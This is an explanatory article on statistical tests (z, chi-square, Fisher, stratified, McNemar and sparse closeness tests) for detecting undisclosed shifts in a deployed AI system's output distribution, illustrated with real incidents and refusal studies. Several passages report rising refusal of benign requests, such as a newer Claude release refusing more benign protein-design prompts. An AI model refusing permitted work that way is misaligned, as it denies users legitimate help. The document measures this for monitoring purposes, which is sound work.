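# Two-sample and closeness tests for detecting shifts in an AI system's output distribution

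## What is compared when a model's outputs are monitored

A two-sample test uses samples from two unknown probability distributions to decide whether to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. A closeness test is a two-sample test for discrete data that is also guaranteed to distinguish equal distributions from ones at least a stated distance apart. Both came out of general statistics and theoretical computer science. Researchers now also apply them to AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because these systems can change without notice to the people who depend on them.

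The tests compare the system's responses. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software draws one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt sent twice can therefore produce different responses, so a single odd response is poor evidence of a change. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to select the most probable token every time, does not always remove this variation. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, sent one request 20 times to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat at this setting. The model refused six times and answered with a number the other fourteen.

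A system's output distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a stated prompt or mix of prompts. This distribution stays constant as long as the system does. Nobody outside the company can observe it directly. An outside observer can only collect a batch of outputs in one period and another batch later, then work out whether the same distribution could plausibly have produced both.

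### Why one model name can cover several systems

Customers usually reach a model by name through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. The model is one part of the system that produces the response, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts possible changes by where in that system they occur. A provider can train the model's weights further or quantize them, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. Without changing the weights, it can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede whatever the user types. It can also adjust the safety classifiers that block some requests and answers, or the routing rules that determine which server handles each request. The chatbot and the API may also differ while carrying the same model name. The paper calls a change a silent update when it materially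 affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it.

Providers disclose some of these changes. According to DeepSeek's release notes, the identifier deepseek-chat pointed to a succession of models across ten releases in nineteen months. A change can also affect one product but not another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints to a new system prompt, a different default reasoning effort and a caching change, none of which affected the API. Anyone sampling the API that month would have been right to find nothing wrong.

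Other changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error much more frequent, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on August 31. Meanwhile, a misconfiguration on servers running Google's TPU chips had begun to give high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third bug, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

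About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sells access to the same models, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. So for some weeks, the same model name had different output distributions depending on where a customer bought access. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

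### How little an outsider can check

Anthropic published its account voluntarily, after the fact. Abraham and Bucknall scored companies on what customers can normally learn from public documents and ordinary API access. They covered nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve models made by others. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. All nine offer identifiers that include a version or date. Five document an identifier that customers can pin to one fixed version, and two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

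None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering an API call is the one covered by the published safety evaluation. The model name returned with a response is the provider's claim, and a pinned name does not identify the classifier or system prompt in use. Among the hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves each model. However, the host Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the deployed files, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can later confirm that the files are identical.

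One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence afterwards. A low score means missing disclosure, and a company that receives one may still be acting well in private. The zero on matching is the most reliable result, because the two searched specifically for counterexamples and found none. That leaves the responses as the main evidence an outsider has. Even collecting them may raise contractual problems, because six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

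### Live traffic and fixed prompts

A batch of responses can be a sample from either of two distributions. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. In live traffic, users send prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, and the system gives response $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$, so a log of prompts and responses is a sample from the joint distribution $\pi(x)P(y \mid x)$. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this notation for auditing commercial APIs. The second distribution is the conditional distribution $P(y \mid x)$ of responses to a given prompt. An observer samples it by sending probes, which are prompts chosen in advance and sent repeatedly.

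The joint distribution of prompts and outputs can change even when the conditional distribution of outputs given prompts does not. Suppose an assistant refuses 1% of programming questions and 30% of medical ones, and that 10% of its traffic is medical and the rest is programming. It then refuses 3.9% of all requests. If the medical share rises to 30% the next month, the overall refusal rate rises to 9.7%, although the system hasn't changed. A test comparing the two months of logs would correctly reject equality, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had become more cautious.

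The overall refusal rate can also stay the same when the model's behavior changes. If the medical share of questions falls from 10% to 5% while the refusal rate on medical questions rises from 30% to 59%, the overall rate is still 3.9%.

A little algebra separates the two cases. The l1 distance between two distributions is the sum, over all categories, of the absolute differences in probability. If only the prompt mix changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the l1 distance between the two joint distributions is exactly the l1 distance between $\pi$ and $\pi'$, which is 0.4 in the first example. If the prompt mix is the same both times and the system changes from $P$ to $Q$, the distance is

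$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\lVert P(\cdot \mid x) - Q(\cdot \mid x)\rVert_1 ,$$

an average of the distances prompt by prompt. Everything in that sum comes from the system. This is why Gao and colleagues put the same $\pi$ on both sides of the hypothesis they test. The cost of fixing the prompts is coverage, since a prompt outside the chosen set has weight zero and a change confined to such prompts contributes nothing.

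Scarso and colleagues report a real case of a response shift. They asked several models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biology rejects. In late October 2025, Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92 through its website, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, its scores there ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. The mean through the API was 24.8 both times. These early rounds were small and exploratory, but the prompt's wording stayed the same, so a change in users' questions cannot explain the jump. Grok's developer, xAI, published no documentation of a change.

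### The multinomial model and the vocabulary of testing

To compare two batches by counting, an analyst first needs a list of $k$ categories such that every response falls into exactly one. For a probe that calls for a yes or a no, the list might be "yes", "no" and "anything else". Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the probabilities of the categories when the first batch is collected, and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ their probabilities for the second. If the first batch holds $m$ independent responses, its counts $X_1, \dots, X_k$ follow the multinomial distribution:

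$$\Pr(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_k = x_k) = \frac{m!}{x_1! \cdots x_k!}\; p_1^{x_1} \cdots p_k^{x_k}.$$

The second batch follows the same formula with $q$ in place of $p$. With several probes, each sent a set number of times, there is one such formula per probe.

Even under this simple model, judging the counts by eye is risky. A category with probability 0.04 has an expected count of 4 in a batch of 100, with a standard deviation of nearly 2, so an unchanged system could easily produce 2 such responses one week and 6 the next.

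The null hypothesis is that $p = q$. A test can raise a false alarm by rejecting this hypothesis when the distributions are equal, or it can miss a real difference. The level, $\alpha$, is the permitted probability of a false alarm, often 0.05. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given kind, and it depends on the difference and on $m$. Many tests report a p-value, which is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, as measured by the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies the usual rule to one prompt sent to two APIs, rejecting the null hypothesis and concluding that the APIs are not identical if the estimated p-value is below $\alpha$. The probability that something changed also depends on how often such systems change and on the power of the test, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean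 a 97% chance of a change.

No test has good power against every difference, because two distributions can be as close as one likes without being equal. A closeness test therefore comes with a distance, $\epsilon$. It must keep false alarms rare when $p = q$ and misses rare when

$$\lVert p - q\rVert_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} |p_j - q_j| \ge \epsilon,$$

and it promises nothing about differences in between. The l1 distance runs from 0, for equal distributions, to 2, for distributions with no response in common. Half of it is the total variation distance, the largest change in probability that any set of categories undergoes. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, some class of responses has become 5 percentage points more common, and no class has shifted by more than that.

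Anthropic's routing bug illustrates the scale of these shifts. If a share $\delta$ of the requests with some prompt goes to a faulty server, the l1 distance between the old and new output distributions is $\delta$ times the distance between the healthy and faulty servers' distributions, so it is at most $2\delta$. For a prompt misrouted at the average rate, the shift was therefore at most 0.016 for weeks from early August, and at most 0.32 at the later peak.

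The model assumes that the responses in a batch are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that the list of categories is fixed without regard to the data. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) makes the first two assumptions when one model receives one query repeatedly, which is a reasonable starting point for separate calls to a stable system. The 2025 incident violated both assumptions. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and a batch collected across August 29 would have mixed two different error rates.

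The fixed list is hard to construct because a model can produce so many different responses. Gao and colleagues give Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,256 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{1277}$ different responses of 250 tokens. In practice the analyst has to group responses, which can reduce the l1 distance between two distributions but never increase it. If a change occurs entirely within one group, comparing the grouped distributions can't detect it.

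### Equal averages, different distributions

A benchmark score is an extreme case of such grouping. The most common way to check a model is to rerun a set of questions with known answers and see whether the average score has changed. Suppose a system answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability 0.7 and gives each of three wrong answers with probability 0.1. After an update, it still answers correctly with probability 0.7, but it now gives one of the wrong answers with probability 0.3 and never gives the other two. Accuracy is unchanged, but the l1 distance between the two output distributions is 0.4, and the change is a problem for a user whose work depends on that error being rare.

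Gao and colleagues add that auditors of APIs typically use greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step. This checks only whether the most probable tokens agree, whereas most users receive samples from the whole distribution. Comparing the averages of numerical answers can also miss differences between distributions. In the ratings that Scarso and colleagues collected through APIs in November 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged 25 and a version of Grok 4 averaged 24.2, but Claude Opus 4 answered 25 in all 20 runs while Grok 4's answers ranged from 15 to 40.

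Averaging over prompts can also hide changes because gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report a small manual trial with 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times. Across versions of Claude, performance held steady on database and authentication tasks but drifted on tasks requiring structured output. They also report a database function that passed every check with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, which they take as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. That may be the cause, but with so few runs the failure could equally be ordinary randomness in an unchanged system. Two-sample tests are designed to distinguish between these explanations.

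Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting in 2025. The company thinks this was partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A run in which the model makes a mistake and then fixes it is scored as a pass, the same as a run with no mistakes. Finer categories would separate the two runs, but they would also spread the same $m$ responses over more cells, and many of those cells would hold one response or none.

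## Comparing refusal rates and other small sets of categories

When there are only a few categories and each holds plenty of responses, standard statistical tests can compare two batches. Refusals are the simplest case. A response either is a refusal or isn't, so $k = 2$ and a batch of $m$ responses can be summarized by the number of refusals. The standard tests apply unchanged as long as the responses are independent. Sending the same prompts many times makes that assumption less accurate, and the results then need correcting.

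### The two-proportion z test

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of refusals in the first and second batch, and let $p$ and $q$ be the refusal probabilities behind them. The two-proportion z test divides the observed difference in rates by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat q - \hat p}{\sqrt{2\,\hat r(1-\hat r)/m}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{X}{m}, \quad \hat q = \frac{Y}{m}, \quad \hat r = \frac{X+Y}{2m}.$$

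The pooled rate $\hat r$ appears because, under the null hypothesis, both batches estimate the same probability. If $p = q$ and the counts are large, $z$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose an assistant refuses 60 of 2,000 requests one month and 80 of 2,000 the next. The rates are 3% and 4%, the pooled rate is 3.5%, and the standard error of the difference is 0.0058, so $z$ is about 1.72 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.085. An unchanged system would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve, so the rise of a third is only weak evidence of a change. But the data don't show that the system stayed the same, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 2.1.

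The normal approximation needs enough refusals and enough non-refusals. The usual rule of thumb is an expected count of at least 5 in every cell of the table. The example meets this, with 70 expected refusals per batch.

### Several response types

Many analysts want a finer scale than refusal or no refusal, for instance "refuses", "partly complies" and "complies". Pearson's chi-square test handles any fixed number of categories. If the two batches come from the same distribution, the best estimate of the expected count of category $j$ in each batch is the average of the two observed counts. Pearson's statistic squares each deviation from the expected count, divides by that count, and sums over every cell. With batches of equal size it simplifies to

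$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{(X_j - Y_j)^2}{X_j + Y_j}.$$

For fixed $k$ and large expected counts, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom if the output distribution has not changed. With two categories it equals $z^2$, so the 60-against-80 example gives 2.96 and the same p-value as before.

Adding a third category can reveal a change that the refusal count alone leaves in doubt. Suppose the first batch contains 60 refusals, 140 partial answers and 1,800 full answers, and the second contains 80, 100 and 1,820. The chi-squared statistic is 9.63 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.008, and most of the statistic comes from the change in partial answers. If partial answers had stayed at 140, the third category would have added a degree of freedom without adding evidence, and the p-value would have risen from 0.085 for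 refusals alone to 0.23.

Real releases can differ in just this way. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four commercial models and later to their successors. Annotators rated how harmful each response was and marked generic refusals separately. These are the shares of ratings, computed from the published counts:

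| Model | Generic refusal | Harmless engagement | Some harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 76.5% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 19.1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 35.5% | 62.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 44.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 30.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 26.1% | 33.9% |

The l1 distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5 across the three columns is about 1.25, out of a possible 2. Merging refusals with harmless engagement, as a plain harmfulness score does, reduces the distance to 0.15. GPT-5 nearly stopped giving generic refusals, but most of its answers to hostile prompts were still harmless.

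The counts also contradict the paper's description of Claude as the family with the highest refusal rates in both generations. Testing them requires care because each response received 12 to 16 ratings, and ratings of the same response are not independent. Treating every rating as an independent observation would give a $z$ of about 13 for the rise in Qwen's refusals, while using the 726 responses per model as the sample size gives roughly 3.5.

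### Fisher's exact test for small counts

When refusals are too rare for the normal approximation, Fisher's exact test avoids it. The test takes the total number of refusals, $t = X + Y$, as given and asks how they would split between the batches if every response were equally likely to be one of them. For equal batches the probability of finding $x$ refusals in the first is

$$\Pr(X = x \mid X+Y = t) = \frac{\binom{m}{x}\binom{m}{t-x}}{\binom{2m}{t}}.$$

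The formula does not depend on the unknown refusal rate, so the test's false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level at any sample size. The two-sided p-value is the total probability of all splits no more likely than the observed one.

Scarso and colleagues provide a case that needs Fisher's exact test. GPT-5.1 Chat refused their prompt in 6 of 20 runs, then in 3 of 20 in the next round. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.45, so the drop is weak evidence that the model had become less likely to refuse. With only 20 runs per round, the difference would have reached the 5% level only if the second round had no refusals. The z test gives a p-value of 0.26, but the expected count is only 4.5 refusals per round.

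Small batches are enough when the difference is extreme. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through the website and never through the API. Even with only four runs in each batch, four refusals against none gives a p-value of 0.03.

Fisher's test loses some power in exchange for its guarantee, because a small table allows only a few possible p-values and the real false-alarm rate is often well below the permitted rate. For 60 against 80, its p-value is about 0.10, slightly higher than the z test's.

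Refusals can be this rare in ordinary use. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counts explicit refusals to open-ended questions, with 400 responses per language from each model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini-3-Flash never. Of GPT-4o's 16 refusals, 8 were in Zulu, 6 in Swahili and none in English. Fisher's test comparing Zulu with English gives a p-value of about 0.008, but this is too low because Zulu was chosen here after seeing the counts.

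### How many responses a change requires

An analyst can work out in advance how large the batches must be. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard formula is

$$m = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2r(1-r)} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}\right)^2}{(q-p)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. For a rise from 3% to 4%, the formula gives about 5,300 responses per batch. With 2,000 per batch, as in the example, the test would detect such a rise only about 41% of the time, so its failure to reject is weak evidence of stability.

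The size of the change affects the required sample size most, because its square is in the denominator. Detecting a rise from 3% to 3.5% takes about 19,700 responses per batch, compared with about 750 for a rise from 3% to 6%. With two categories, the l1 distance is $\epsilon = 2|q-p|$, so a rise from 3% to 4% is a shift of 0.02. For a given refusal rate, the necessary $m$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$.

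The number of responses needed also depends on the starting rate. Detecting a one-point rise from 30% takes about 33,300 responses per batch, because rates closer to 50% vary more from batch to batch. At very low rates, even a doubling is hard to detect. For GPT-5.4's rate of 0.06%, it would take about 39,000 responses per batch, because doubling the rate adds only six refusals per 10,000 responses.

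### Shifts that cancel out

A test on the overall refusal rate can't detect a shift that leaves that rate unchanged, however large the batches are. Suppose each batch has 1,000 English and 1,000 German requests. The assistant refuses 30 requests in each language in the first batch, then 15 in English and 45 in German in the second. The total is 60 both times, so the z statistic is exactly zero, even though refusals halved in English and rose by 50% in German.

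A stratified test compares like with like. It computes the difference in refusals $d_s = Y_s - X_s$ within each stratum $s$ (a language, say, or a topic) along with that difference's estimated variance $v_s = 2m_s\hat r_s(1-\hat r_s)$, where $m_s$ is the number of responses in the stratum per batch. The strata can then contribute in either of two ways:

$$Q = \sum_s \frac{d_s^2}{v_s} \qquad \text{or} \qquad M = \frac{\left(\sum_s d_s\right)^2}{\sum_s v_s}.$$

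Up to a small correction, $M$ is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic, the standard choice in medical research. It adds the differences before squaring, so in the example −15 and +15 cancel and $M$ is zero. $Q$ squares the differences before adding them, so they don't cancel. Its value is 8.23 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.016), and it detects the shift.

$M$ is more sensitive than $Q$ when a change is spread evenly across topics. If the earlier rise from 60 to 80 refusals is divided evenly among ten topics, with two extra refusals in each, $M$ still gives a p-value of about 0.085, while $Q$, with its ten degrees of freedom, gives about 0.98. Someone monitoring for both kinds of change can run both tests, each at half the overall significance level, provided the strata are fixed before anyone looks at the counts.

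The studies give reason to expect uneven shifts. In Ford and colleagues' table of attack success rates, text prompts provoked harmful answers from GPT-5 less often than from GPT-4o (26% against 30%), but image prompts did so much more often (27% against 9%). Their main text gives conflicting figures for GPT-4o in one place, though the harm scores from their fitted model show the same directions of change as the table for both prompt types.

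The size of a shift in refusal rate can also depend on the prompt's language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tests the effect of adding a prefix that invokes a supreme court to prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Averaged over five topics with 200 texts each, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German. The effect on another model, Apertus, was much weaker in German than in French. A company that added such a prefix to its system prompt would therefore raise refusals by different amounts for users of different languages.

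### Pairing responses by prompt

With a fixed set of probes, an analyst can stratify all the way down to the individual prompt. McNemar's test pairs each response in the first batch with a response to the same prompt in the second and ignores every pair that agrees. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the later response is a refusal and $c$ the number in which only the earlier one is. If nothing has changed, the disagreements should fall equally often on either side, and

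$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Pairing removes the variation between prompts, which is large when a system nearly always refuses some and nearly never refuses others.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) applied the test to three releases of Claude Opus in *RefusalBench*. They sent each release 141 protein-design prompts five times each, divided equally among benign targets, borderline targets and targets with recognised dual-use risk. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time, with few offsetting changes behind the equal rates. Of 703 matched pairs, only 4.5 refused in three and only 4.6 refused in another three. Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% of the time. When it was compared with 4.6, only 4.7 refused in 112 pairs and only 4.6 refused in one, giving a test statistic of 107.

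The five trials of a prompt are not independent, so that statistic overstates the evidence. If we take the majority answer for each prompt, 23 prompts changed to refusal and none changed the other way, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Of the 23, 21 were benign prompts, where the refusal rate rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. The rate on dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so the stricter release refused no additional dual-use requests, which the overall rate could not have shown.

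The tests also don't show which part of the system changed. Of the refusals from the Claude models, 99.8% cited safety policy as the reason, and Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a filter that uses a few standard refusals. If so, the difference between releases may come partly from the filter around the model.

### How much refusals vary when nothing has changed

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often an unchanged model switches between refusing and answering. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model tested.

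Some of that instability comes from varying the temperature, which changes the output distribution itself. With the temperature held at 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts changed label across the five seeds. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, partly because the labelling was inconsistent. Instability also varied widely by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label on 89% of copyright requests, but this happened on none of the self-harm prompts.

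Such flips don't prevent a comparison of overall rates, because the z test already allows for this randomness, and in a paired comparison they should go both ways in similar numbers. They become a problem when an analyst counts every changed answer as evidence of a changed system. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) estimated how many flips to subtract, using multiple-choice questions about social bias on which the right answer is to decline. Between runs of the same small model, under 1% of abstentions turned into stereotyped answers for the two steadiest models, compared with 27% for the least steady. These abstentions are not safety refusals, but the same reasoning applies.

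Rath also simulated changes to one model's records. When 5% of abstentions became stereotyped answers, comparing overall abstention rates detected the change in 87% of simulations. When the same share of abstentions moved to other questions, that comparison detected the change in 10% of simulations, while a question-by-question comparison that allowed for normal movement between runs detected it in 95%. McNemar's test would also miss this kind of change, because the gains and losses balance. Detecting it requires repeated runs of the old system to establish how much movement is normal.

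### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study that first drew wide attention to the problem, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,506 opinion-survey questions, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5 kept answering almost everything, but 27% of its opinions changed. As a baseline, the study ran each version twice and found 2.8% disagreement for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness accounts for only part of the change.

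Chen and colleagues also sent 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, a difference with a p-value below 0.001 if the responses are independent. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. They describe GPT-3.5 as less conservative in June, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so 100 questions were too few to settle whether it was.

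The dispute was over what the differences meant. The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, using only primes. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". The answers had changed dramatically, but neither version was really checking for factors. Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But many of their randomly chosen composites had obvious factors such as 2 or 5, whereas the critique had excluded numbers with factors below 30.

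The critics raised a similar objection about programming. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that wasn't code, the share passing the tests rose from 52% to 70% between the earlier version and the June one, so whether the same outputs show a decline or an improvement depends on whether formatting marks count as failure.

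## How many samples are needed when categories outnumber observations

Pearson's test needs an expected count of about five in every cell. Suppose an observer records the first token of each response from Llama 3, whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Even if every token were equally likely, the test would need about 640,000 responses per batch, and real token frequencies are so uneven that almost no batch would meet the requirement. Closeness tests are designed for such sparse data, where most categories appear only a few times or never.

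### Testing without learning

The obvious approach is to estimate both distributions and compare the estimates. Estimating an arbitrary distribution over $k$ categories to within l1 distance $\epsilon$ takes $k/\epsilon^2$ observations, up to a constant factor. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, explain why this number must grow in proportion to $k$. If a distribution is uniform over a randomly chosen half of the categories, an observer who has seen only a small fraction of that half can't guess the rest, so the estimate's l1 error will be close to 1.

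Their own test, first published in 2000, relies on collisions, which are pairs of responses in the same category. Two responses from the first distribution collide with probability $\sum p_i^2$, and a response from each distribution collide with probability $\sum p_i q_i$. These probabilities are related by

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i q_i .$$

If the distributions are equal, collisions should be as common between the batches as within them. A batch of $m$ responses contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the batch roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Testing whether two distributions are equal can therefore take fewer samples than learning them.

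The left side of the formula is the squared l2 distance, which can be tiny even when the l1 distance is large. Two distributions that are uniform over opposite halves of Llama 3's vocabulary share no tokens, yet their l2 distance is only 0.0056. Moving 0.4 percentage points of probability from one token to another produces the same distance. When some tokens are common, random variation in their counts easily hides such a small difference. Batu and colleagues therefore compared the frequencies of common categories directly and used collisions only for the rest.

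Their test needs on the order of $k^{2/3}\log k/\epsilon^{8/3}$ observations, which was the first bound to grow more slowly than $k$. But the bound grows quickly as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, it gives about 2.2 million responses for Llama 3's vocabulary and $\epsilon = 0.2$, compared with 3.2 million for learning the distribution.

### The statistic of Chan and colleagues

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, replaced the two stages with a single sum:

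$$Z = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(X_i - Y_i)^2 - T_i}{T_i},$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are again the counts of category $i$ in the two batches, $T_i$ is their sum, and categories that appear in neither batch contribute zero. Suppose someone asks a model ten times to name a city, then does the same a month later:

| Answer | $X$ | $Y$ | $(X-Y)^2 - X - Y$ | Contribution to $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
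| Tokyo | 2 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Lima | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Oslo | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cairo | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Rome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quito | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delhi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.8. The observed frequencies differ by an l1 distance of 1.2 out of a possible 2, but much of that distance comes from answers that appeared only once. Two small batches from an unchanged system would also differ in this way, so the large distance alone doesn't show that the system changed.

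If the system is unchanged, $p_i = q_i$ for every category, so each appearance of category $i$ is equally likely to fall in either batch. When the category appears $j$ times in the two batches together, $X_i$ therefore behaves like the number of heads in $j$ fair coin flips. The variance of $X_i$ is $j/4$, and the expected value of $(X_i - Y_i)^2$ is four times that, or $j$. Subtracting $X_i + Y_i = j$ leaves zero. Chan and colleagues simplify the proof by letting the batch sizes follow a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, which makes the flips exactly independent. With two fixed batches of $m$, the mean of $Z$ is between $-1$ and $0$.

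A category seen once contributes exactly zero, because $(1-0)^2 - 1 = 0$. This makes sense because a single appearance has to fall in one batch or the other, whether or not the system has changed. More generally, if $p_i$ and $q_i$ differ, the expected contribution of a category seen $j$ times is

$$(j-1)\left(\frac{p_i - q_i}{p_i + q_i}\right)^2 .$$

Only a category's appearances after the first provide evidence. In the fair-coin model, the contribution of a category seen $j$ times has variance $2(1 - 1/j)$. Summing these variances over the table and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a total of 1.8 is well within the range of chance.

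For batches of equal size, $Z$ is Pearson's chi-squared statistic minus the number of categories observed, which in the table is 10.8 − 9. The standard chi-squared critical values are unreliable when the data are sparse, because they assume a variance of about 2 per category, while a category seen only once adds none. An analyst can instead find the threshold with a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the observations between the two batches and recomputes the statistic. Reshuffling doesn't change the number of observed categories, so Pearson's statistic and $Z$ give the same p-value in this test. A normal approximation can also provide the threshold under suitable conditions.

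### From mean and variance to a sample size

The test works when there are enough responses for the mean of $Z$ under a real difference to be several times its standard deviation.

Let $\lambda_i = m(p_i + q_i)$ be the expected number of appearances of category $i$ in the two batches together. Averaging the previous formula over the possible values of $j$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \sum_i \left(\frac{p_i - q_i}{p_i + q_i}\right)^2 \left(\lambda_i - 1 + e^{-\lambda_i}\right).$$

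For a rare category, the last factor is about $\lambda_i^2/2$, so the category contributes about $m^2(p_i - q_i)^2/2$. A common category contributes about $m(p_i-q_i)^2/(p_i+q_i)$. The evidence from a rare category grows with the square of the batch size because it depends on seeing the category at least twice.

For a given l1 distance, the mean is smallest when the difference is spread thinly over many categories. Chan and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that if the distance is at least $\epsilon$, then

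$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \ge \frac{m^2\epsilon^2}{4k + 2m}.$$

When the distributions are equal, only categories seen at least twice add to the variance, and each adds less than 2. At most $k$ categories can be seen twice, and at most $m$ when there are $2m$ responses in total, so the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{2\min(k,m)}$. Unequal distributions add another term to the variance, but Chan and colleagues show that it changes the sample requirement by only a constant factor.

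If $m < k$, the mean is at least $m^2\epsilon^2/(6k)$ and the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{2m}$. The mean dominates once $m^{3/2}$ exceeds a constant times $k/\epsilon^2$, or equivalently once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$. If $m \ge k$, the mean is at least $m\epsilon^2/6$ and the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{2k}$, so $m$ must exceed a constant times $k^{1/2}/\epsilon^2$. Together these give the requirement

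$$m \approx \max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\epsilon^{4/3}},\; \frac{k^{1/2}}{\epsilon^2}\right), \text{ up to a constant factor.}$$

For $k = 128{,}256$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first term is about 21,700 and the second about 9,000. Ignoring constant factors, the test therefore needs about 21,700 responses per batch, compared with about 3.2 million to learn the distribution. Halving $\epsilon$ to 0.1 raises the requirement to about 55,000. The second term is larger only when $\epsilon$ falls below $k^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.05 for this vocabulary.

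These figures count independent observations. The tokens within one response depend on one another, so a single response of 21,700 tokens would not do.

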